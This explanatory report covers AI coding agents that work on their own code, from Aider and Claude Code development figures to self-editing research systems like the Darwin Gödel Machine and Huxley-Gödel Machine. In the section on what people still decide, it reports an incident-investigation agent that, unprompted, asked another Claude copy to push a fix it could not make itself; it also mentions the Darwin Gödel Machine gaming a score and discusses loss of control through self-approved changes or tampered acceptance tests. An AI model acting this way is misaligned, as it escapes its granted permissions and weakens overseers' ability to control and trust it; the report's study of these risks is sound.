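# AI systems that improve their own code, and how control of them passes to others

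## What it means for an AI tool to work on its own code

A coding agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it read, edit and run code over many steps. Since the agent is largely software, its developers can have it work on its own source code, and some now do so routinely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. One technical question is whether each improvement makes the next one easier, and by how much. Another question is who will control these tools, since other people have reason to copy, steal or tamper with a program that can help build its successor, and its developers may lose control of it.

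Suppose a developer maintains a coding agent and finds a bug in it. Whenever a command runs for longer than two minutes, the agent drops the output and starts the command again. The developer opens the agent in the folder that holds its own source code and describes the bug. The agent finds the function that handles timeouts, rewrites it, runs some tests and presents the edit. The developer reads the edit, merges it and restarts the agent.

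The fix changed a few lines of the harness, the ordinary program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are exactly the same after the restart, so the model has learned nothing from the episode. The next session will have no record of the work unless the harness stored a note about it. Even the session that wrote the fix probably kept running the old timeout code until it closed, since most programs load their files when they start.

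### The layers of a system's code

Surveys divide an agent into slightly different parts. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) separates the model from the harness and adds the environment the agent works in. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that operate robots, also counts the robot's body as part of the agent. For software that works on itself, four layers matter: the harness, the code and data that train the model, the weights, and the software and chips underneath. A change takes from seconds to years to reach the next version, depending on the layer.

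Harness edits are the quickest. Dong and colleagues divide the harness into memory, tools and orchestration, which is the code that controls when to call the model, how to check its results and when to stop. An agent can open and rewrite all three parts. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Pi, a coding agent with four built-in tools in which everything else is an extension. The agent can write a new extension, reload it and carry on with a tool it did not have a minute earlier. In a longer run described in the essay, an agent revised the harness around the Chinese model Kimi K3 over 17 hours, for about $50 of computing, and the score rose from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks. Changes to a product with many users take longer to reach them, because each change has to go through a release and each user has to install it.

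The layer below the harness is the code that makes the model, which collects and filters text, generates practice problems, computes rewards and runs the training. Editing this code doesn't change the model already in use. The edit takes effect when someone next trains a model with it, which can be within minutes at small scale. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's prediction error on held-back text falls. About 700 experiments yielded about 20 changes that transferred, and these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. For a leading commercial model, the same kind of edit reaches users only after a training run that lasts weeks or months and the testing that precedes a release.

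A model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, which nobody edits the way they would edit a file. In practice, an agent changes its own weights only through training. It changes the data or the training code, and a training run produces new weights. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, can take hours or days instead of months. Some experimental systems also adjust the weights while the model is in use, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that these updates last only for a session.

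The bottom layer is the chips and the software that drives them, including kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that varies programs and keeps those that score best, sped up a kernel for training Google's Gemini models by 23%. Engineers can use a faster kernel in the next training run, which makes the run cheaper, but the resulting model is no more capable unless they spend the savings on more training. A better chip takes years to design, manufacture and install. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication among the things that could hold back AI progress.

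*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of self-improvement loops in which τ is the time between a gain in an AI's capability and the resulting speedup in research. People say "the AI improved itself" about both a harness edit and a new chip, though τ can be an afternoon for the edit and several years for the chip.

### Retrying, improving, and improving the improver

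Suppose the agent's first attempt at the timeout bug fails a test, so it reads the error message, edits the function again and passes. This retry improved the output but not the agent. For Liu and colleagues, revising an output does not improve the agent unless the revision also changes something the agent will use again. This holds however good the feedback is, and even if someone keeps the corrected file. When the agent works on its own source code, though, the corrected file is something it will use again. The file is an ordinary task output until the merge, and it becomes part of the agent after the restart.

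A lasting change of that sort is self-improvement, provided the agent really does work better afterwards. The 17-hour run on Kimi K3's harness is a larger example: later tasks ran with better retries and better detection of loops. Changes to a harness accumulate, and a bad edit stays just as a good one does, so Dong and colleagues attach a condition. Let *x* be the part that changes, *ξ* the experience from the agent's tasks, and *Φ* the procedure that turns experience into an edit. In slightly simplified notation, the procedure forms a new version

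*x′* = *Φ*(*x*, *ξ*)

and the agent keeps it only if *J*(*x′*) ≥ *J*(*x*), where *J* is the success rate on later tasks that played no part in forming the edit. Many of the systems in the survey use a weaker gate, such as a check that the new program runs.

That rule does not change *Φ*, the procedure that forms each edit. An agent could apply the rule a thousand times and improve each time while still finding its edits in the same way. For recursive self-improvement, Dong and colleagues require that "the improved agent improves its improved self". An edit must therefore change *Φ*, so that the changed procedure forms the next edit. They also require evidence that the changed procedure produces a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old one.

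The timeout fix might qualify. If the agent's full test suite takes five minutes, the old agent could never see the results of a complete run and the new one can, so the new agent may well make sounder edits to itself later. This is a guess until someone runs both versions from the same starting point with the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the developers of a system called MetaRSI made this kind of comparison. They made two copies of one released system, then used the original improvement procedure on one and an updated procedure on the other. The original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

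Improvement procedures need to be compared from the same starting point. A system in its tenth round has usually improved already, so a procedure that does well there may owe its results to what it started with. Few researchers have made the comparison properly. Among 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 4 that compared an earlier procedure with a later one from identical starting points and with equal budgets. The later procedure did better in three, and the fourth had mixed results. Dong and colleagues found no such comparison among the robot systems they reviewed.

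Other writers define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet". That definition depends on how little people do, while the strict one depends on what happens to the improvement procedure. A loop could meet the strict definition by beating its frozen copy, even if engineers approved every edit by hand. A system that built each successor alone, by one fixed recipe, would meet Anthropic's definition but fail the comparison with a frozen copy. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* adds another requirement, that the system also make its own tests harder without becoming able to cheat on them. An agent could get better at finding edits without meeting that requirement, since its test could stay the same.

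### What the "self" is

All these definitions depend on the word "self", and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly it refers to. In the bug-fix example, the model proposed a change to the harness, not to itself. The two may even belong to different companies, since a firm can build a harness around a model it rents. And if enough rounds of editing replace most of the source code, that code can't be what makes it the same system over time.

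A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats "self-improvement" as a purely structural term, meaning only that the process refers back to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, with no single program rewriting itself. Researchers use the term loosely. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and found that the loop modified part of the system running it in 58%, modified a component that the system went on to use in 28%, and worked on a separate target in 14%. The structural reading is probably the most useful one for questions of control, because it draws attention to the parts of the process, and different parties can control different parts.

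It is also close to the oldest version of the idea. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In the published version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. His argument does not require a program to open its own source files, only that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

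The idea of an AI working on its own code owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) used the name "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He contrasts weak with strong self-improvement. Human culture is weak self-improvement, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but the brains that do the work stay about the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the intelligence that does the improving. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, does not improve itself at all in Yudkowsky's view, since it applies a fixed set of routines and stops when they find nothing more to optimize. By these standards, a frozen model that keeps revising its harness looks closer to culture than to seed AI, unless the revisions also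 make it better at revising.

Yudkowsky thought that while an AI had remade only a few small components of itself, the knock-on effects would probably be small compared with the work of the human programmers. Jürgen Schmidhuber soon gave the idea of a self-improving AI a strict mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving the rewrite useful. The strict definition rests on a distinction between getting better at tasks and getting better at improving, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Yudkowsky's early writings.

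### Control, and who else may come to hold it

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition, but *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes it.

In practice, controlling an AI system means being able to decide who runs it, how it changes and whether it stops. A company that hosts a model on its own computers and offers it as a service can do all three, because it can close accounts, release new versions or switch the service off. Running a model requires its weights and enough hardware. Whoever can approve edits controls how the system changes. In an automatic loop, that control also belongs to whoever sets the acceptance test, which is the benchmark or reviewer that determines which edits stay. Stopping a system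 requires access to the machines or authority over the people who have it.

Software is easy to copy, so others can gain control of a version without the developer losing control of the original. Someone who takes the weights and has the hardware to run them gains all three abilities over the copy, while the developer keeps all three over the original. However, the developer can no longer ensure that no other version runs.

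The other party may be a thief who copies weights or source code without permission. It may be a rival that trains its own model on the tool's answers, without copying the files, and so has full control of an imitation. A customer can receive the weights under a contract. A government can buy a system, order changes to it or forbid its use. Somebody can also tamper with the self-improvement loop without having a copy of the system. A single edit that passes the acceptance test lets that person influence how the developer's own system changes, though the developer still runs the system and can stop it.

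Control could also pass to the system itself. If an AI made and approved its own changes faster than anyone could review them, its developers might still legally own it but be unable to direct it. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

The layers a party holds also determine what it can do next. A stolen copy of ordinary software becomes outdated unless someone maintains it. Someone with a coding agent's source code and a model capable enough to run in it can use the agent to write the next version of the harness. With the model's weights and modest hardware, they can also fine-tune the model. Training a successor from scratch requires the training code, the data and a great many chips, none of which come with the weights.

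## How developers use a coding tool to build the tool itself

Developers build a coding tool mostly by merging small fixes and features one at a time, even when the tool writes much of its own code. Aider, an open-source coding tool that runs in a terminal, is a good example because its whole history is public.

### One round of work on Aider

In version 0.80.0, Aider's developers fixed a bug in `/run`, a command that runs a program and can pass its output to the model. The bug had prevented automatic testing. Aider wrote 87% of the new code in that release, according to its *Release history*. This is a typical round of development, whether a person or Aider wrote this particular fix.

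A developer picks a bug in Aider, starts Aider in the folder that holds its source code, adds the files that probably need to change and describes what should happen. In Aider's *FAQ*, the developers advise against adding every file, since irrelevant code tends to confuse the model. Aider builds a compact map of the rest of the code and sends it with the request.

The model replies with edits in a fixed format, for example a block of old text and the new text to put in its place. Aider applies the edits and saves them as a commit, an entry in the project's history. It then runs a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes, and runs the tests if the developer has set this up. If something fails, Aider sends the error back to the model and asks for another edit. The developer can read the changed lines and undo them with `/undo`.

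If the change is good, the developer merges it, and users get it when they install the next release. Developers can get it sooner by running Aider from its source folder and restarting it. Their next request then runs in a version whose automatic testing works, so the fix could help with later edits to Aider as well as with users' projects.

Some changes to Aider have also reduced how often it asks the developer for confirmation. It has a mode in which one model plans a change and another writes the edits. Version 0.77.0 added a setting, on by default, that applies those edits without asking.

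Aider's developers don't train the models it runs on. In a recent usage log from the maintainer, OpenAI's models processed about 85% of the text and Google's processed the rest. When developers use Aider on its own code, they improve only the harness, the software around the model. The weights change when another company releases a new model.

### What git can and cannot count

Aider's developers keep its history in git, a program that stores every commit with its author's name, and Aider labels the commits it makes. The `git blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file, so anyone can count the lines that Aider changed last.

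In May 2024, the coding tool Aider had written 1,022 of the 14,219 lines in its own code base, or 7.2% (Aider, 2024). About 61% of those 1,022 lines were in tests, benchmarks and maintenance scripts. Aider had written 37 of the 1,354 lines in the file that holds the shared base of its editing code, and about a quarter of the script that counts the lines it wrote.

The later figures measure the share of *new* lines that Aider wrote in each release. Since version 0.44.0 that share has ranged from 21% to 92% in the main releases, and the developers say it is usually 70–80%. Comparing 7% with 92% would exaggerate the growth, because the 7% figure also counts years of older code. Version 0.43.0, in which Aider wrote 9% of the 424 edited lines, is a fairer starting point. Aider's share in the next four main releases was 29%, 42%, 45% and 58%.

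That rise began shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the release notes describe as the "first model capable of writing such large coherent, useful code edits". The timing suggests that a better external model raised Aider's share more than Aider's work on itself did, though timing alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

The share also varies widely between releases. It was 79% in version 0.84.0, 21% in 0.85.0 and 88% in 0.86.0, a swing too large to be explained by changes in the tool's quality, surely. The notes for 0.85.0 credit fourteen contributors by name, who may have written their code by hand or used other tools. The share varies even more among small bug-fix releases, from 0% to 93%.

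Counting lines with `git blame` is an imperfect way to measure who did the work. It credits only the last commit to touch a line, so an automatic formatter that adjusts the spacing gets credit for the line. Aider's developers think this made the 7% a significant undercount. A person who dictates a function to the tool almost word for word gets no credit for it, and code from a rival AI tool counts as human. Deleted lines aren't counted, even when someone removes a thousand useless ones. The count also leaves out documentation and prompt files. Omitting prompts matters for a tool that works on itself, since they are part of the harness and one reworded instruction can affect every later edit.

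### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic uses its coding agent, Claude Code, across the company, including on Claude Code itself. Outsiders can't repeat the counts the way they can for Aider, because Anthropic keeps the commit history private. Claude Code's source code has leaked, but the files alone don't show who wrote each line.

Anthropic's most careful figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. Anthropic explains that people didn't type all of the remaining lines, since some were generated automatically. Its executives have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April 2026.

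The choice of what to count has caused confusion before. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged code closer to 50% at the time. By October 2026, the figure for Claude Code alone was roughly 90%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Because that figure covers only one product, it shouldn't be read as a rise from the company-wide 80%.

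In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same Anthropic article uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, although output had already begun to rise in 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

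In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", so they did not save anyone four years of work. The company gained a more reliable service, and the value of that is hard to express in years.

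Estimates of time saved can also overstate the gain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) looked at how seven technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Claude Code in January 2026. On the tasks where they used it, they worked an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people give an agent the jobs it does well, along with some they would otherwise have skipped, and the rest of their work may go no faster.

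### Review becomes the slow step

Even when an agent can write a change in minutes, somebody still has to check whether it is correct. Verification, code review and security have replaced writing code as the bottlenecks on the Claude Code team, according to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that customers reported the same problem, with many proposed changes getting "skims rather than deep reads".

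Anthropic responded by having Claude do more of the reviewing. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) summarises the process the Claude Code team now uses. Claude first runs the tests and builds the program, and a second copy of Claude, which hasn't seen the earlier conversation, reads the change. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each reported bug, and only the reports that pass the vote reach the author. A failed test or a separate security review can block the merge. A classifier rates the change's risk, which affects how much human review it needs. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

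After Anthropic introduced automated review, the share of its proposed code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The company also ran the reviewer over old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been a gain, though the reviewer would have missed the rest.

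*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the team's aim as the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A revert undoes a merged change. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. The revert count also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that developers fix with a further change.

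paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in this process is Claude, so the author and the reviewers may overlook the same things. In paddo's own logs, a model from a different family reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs are a small sample, and these may have been unusually difficult changes. Even so, 29 out of 51 is a lot of serious bugs to find after a completed review.

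### Work on the code that trains and runs models

Developers also use coding agents on the programs that train models. Anthropic tests each new release by having Claude speed up the training code of a small AI model as much as it can. The faster version has to pass the same checks for errors as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of 69.61 times for its successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

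These numbers depend on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. Engineers have already worked on a company's production code for years, so it has much less waste left to remove. The comparisons between models, and with a person, are more informative because everyone gets the same task. They show very fast improvement at one kind of work, in which someone else has set the goal and success is measured by how fast the code runs.

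AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system described earlier, did similar work on production code. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the 23% kernel speedup had cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the coding model its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and diagnose test results, and engineers had used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. Early versions can help in this way because training takes weeks and produces usable versions along the way. The announcement did not include an estimate of how much time this saved.

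Much of this work is troubleshooting. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found an obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The fix did not make the model more capable, but it allowed training to continue.

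### Why a share of lines is not a share of progress

The gap between faster coding and faster progress follows from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and an agent makes that part ten times as fast. The week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, so the engineer is about 1.6 times as fast overall. If the agent wrote code instantly, the engineer would still be only about 1.7 times as fast. This calculation doesn't use the share of lines written by AI, which could be 90% in both cases.

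Real projects can do worse than this if the extra code takes longer to review, which makes the remaining 60% grow. They can do better if the agent also speeds up reviewing and debugging, as Anthropic is trying to make it do.

The lines also vary in value. Redwood Research argues that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value, which raises AI's share of the lines much faster than it raises useful output. It guessed that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might become less than twice as productive. One reader objected that this could be true only if the quality of merged code had dropped sharply, and expected at least a fourfold gain. This objection seems wrong, since code can be sound and still not matter much. For example, an engineer who would once have made do with a rough chart might now merge a polished viewer for the same data.

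AI progress also depends on things coding can't supply. Replying to Anthropic's figures, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". An agent can write fifty training experiments in an afternoon, but if its developer only has enough chips available to run five, the other forty-five have to wait.

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 shows how widely the measures can differ. By then Claude was writing most of the company's code, and the scores of Anthropic's models on the speedup test had risen sharply. Yet Anthropic did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and METR's outside testing supported that conclusion. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. It reached much the same conclusion about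 Claude Opus 5. These findings are compatible with an acceleration smaller than a doubling.

### What people still decide

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

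People at Anthropic choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, although the company has early evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. They have given up some routine approvals. Clinton, a senior security executive there, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company uses an internal agent to merge more than half of its code and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. For the rest, people decide in advance which parts of the code base are risky and later check a sample of the automatic approvals.

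When people do review a change, they look at less of it. On one team that O'Reilly describes, five to ten agents examine each change, and the human reviewer usually skims it for obvious problems and poor design, assuming that the agents have checked whether it works. The Claude Code team says that nobody has a complete picture of the code base in their head. This was probably true of many large software projects long before AI, but somebody had usually understood each piece of code when they wrote it. That may no longer be the case for code that an agent wrote and other agents approved.

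People also decide what each agent may do, and a new model can make those limits inadequate. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults in its live service. It can read logs, write documents and post messages in company chat channels, but it can't change the running software. After a model upgrade, the agent found a fault and, without being told to, messaged another copy of Claude that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review step caught the request. The agent's permissions hadn't changed, but the old model had not used them this way. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to take account of the other agents it can reach.

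## How an agent edits its own program and searches for better versions

People choose most of the changes to Aider and Claude Code. Researchers have also built coding agents that run the whole cycle of changes and tests without people. A program picks a version of the agent, the agent edits its own harness, and a benchmark scores the result. These experiments do not change the model's weights. Some include comparison runs, which help show how much of the gain comes from the agent working on itself and how much from trying many edits and keeping the good ones.

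### The Gödel machine

The theoretical ancestor of these systems, the Gödel machine, relies on proofs instead of a benchmark. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the program starts with two parts. One does the machine's main job, such as steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

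The proof searcher writes candidate replacement programs and tries to prove, for one of them, that

*u*(switch to the new program now) > *u*(keep the old program and go on searching)

If the proof searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so a proof of the inequality also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best one available, given the axioms and *u*, and that the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The proof also accounts for how the change affects later changes, since those affect future reward.

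The machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove that they are useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these can include statements that a rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber was not very worried by this, because people couldn't prove those statements either. He also noted that the proof may be easy for some rewrites, such as one that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install.

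For a real coding agent, the axioms are the bigger obstacle. If a rewrite gives the agent a tool for running tests, whether the tool helps depends on how the model reacts to it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. A proof would need axioms that predict what a model with billions of weights will do on tasks it has not yet seen, and no one knows how to write those. Researchers can, however, run the old and new versions on a set of tasks and count the successes. This is much weaker than a proof, since it is evidence only about similar tasks and gives little indication of how the new version will later change itself.

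### Two early systems that test their edits

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own source code and scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. Average scores on fresh instances of the problem rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improved version also beat the original improver on five other problems, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. Because the language model never changed, Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement.

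*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a complete coding agent that edits its own code. In each round, the best version so far studies the results of earlier versions, picks an improvement and makes it. Half of a version's rating comes from its benchmark scores, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check the agent's fixes. On 50 of these issues, SICA's score rose from 17% at the start to 47% in round 9, was down to 27% in round 13 and peaked at 53% in round 14. The 15-round run cost about $7,000. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, which one of its models already answered well on its own, SICA improved little.

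### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Because SICA always builds on its best version, it can spend many rounds on a version that has no good improvements left. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, keeps an archive of working versions and can go back to any of them. It starts from a single, deliberately simple agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files, but can't edit part of a file directly.

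Each round begins with a random draw of a parent from the archive. Let *α*ᵢ be the score of agent *i*, from 0 to 1, and let *n*ᵢ be the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α*ᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ)

and its chance of becoming the parent is *w*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw. The first factor favours high scores: it is 0.047 for an agent that passes 20% of its tasks and 0.5 for one that passes 50%. The second factor favours agents that have had few children. A 50% agent with nine working children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a 20% agent with none.

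A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then examines one of the parent's failures. It receives the agent's code, the log of its attempt, the fix it proposed, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. Its task is to propose one improvement that would help on any project, written up like a bug report on the agent. The parent gets this report as an ordinary coding task on its own source code, and the edited copy is the child.

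Showing o1 the hidden tests risks leaking the answers into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits, although Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes other cases in which the system gamed a score.

The child first tries 10 tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries another 50. On SWE-bench, a child that passes more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then tries 140 more, because a score on 60 tasks is noisy. The archive keeps every child that runs and can edit code, even one that scores below its parent, but low-scoring agents are less likely to be chosen as parents.

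The agent can change only part of *Φ*, the procedure that turns experience into an edit. The selection formula, the rules of the archive, the prompt for o1 and the model that makes the edits (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) stay the same throughout.

### What the DGM gained, and from what

Over 80 rounds, the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The rise was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent scored about the same on those 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so they were probably not easier. The final agent more likely did better on them because the search selected the agent that happened to score highest on those tasks.

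A human developer might have made many of the same edits. The agent gained an editor that could show selected lines and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best, or kept a record of what they had tried and why it had failed. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent but still led to higher-scoring agents.

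Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the search:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the agent still edited itself but gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. A bad edit became the starting point for every later edit. When the system kept the archive but the original agent made every edit, it gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an agent that got better at editing itself.

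The other 11 points are harder to interpret because the two runs had unequal budgets, though the comparison resembles the frozen-copy test for recursive self-improvement described earlier. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with the original agent as editor cost about $10,000. In the full run, about 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with about 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the other. Scoring an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so scoring the roughly 15 extra working agents would account for about $5,000 of the difference.

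The higher share of working children may mean that the improved agents were better at editing themselves. It also gave the full search more candidates to choose from, and the two effects are hard to separate. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The scores are from 2025 and used a model that better ones have since replaced. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several later systems that score between 71% and 78% on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Live-SWE-agent, changes its own tools while working on a task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

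### Why a high score is a poor guide to good descendants

SICA and the DGM are both built on the assumption that a high-scoring agent will make a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by correlating the measure each system uses with the best score later found among an agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the DGM, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA. An agent's score therefore only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do. One possible reason is that a high-scoring agent has already made all the easy improvements.

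The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) looks at the descendants instead. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade, a term that Wang and colleagues take from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define the *clade metaproductivity* of an agent *a* as the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[ max *U*(*a′*) over all *a′* in the final clade of *a* ]

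Here *U* is the score and E is the average over the ways the search might go. Nobody can know this value while the search is still running, so HGM estimates it by pooling all the results so far:

estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose an archive contains agents A, B and C. A and B have three working children each, and C has no children yet. All of these agents, including the children, have taken 20 tests each. The scores are invented.

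| Agent | Its own tests | Its children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| C | 10 of 20 (50%) | none | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Judged by their own scores, A is the best parent and B the worst. The pooled estimate reverses the order because edits to A have mostly made it worse, while edits to B have made it much better. The DGM's formula would favour C (weight 0.50) over A (0.18) and B (0.07). It uses the number of children A and B have, but not how well those children performed. B's children could become parents in either system, so the pooled estimate matters most in deciding whether to create a fourth child from B.

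HGM picks an agent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a range around its clade's pass rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wider for clades with fewer tests, so an untried agent can still be picked over one with a higher estimate. In the example, C would beat B in roughly one draw out of seven. HGM narrows all the ranges as the budget runs out.

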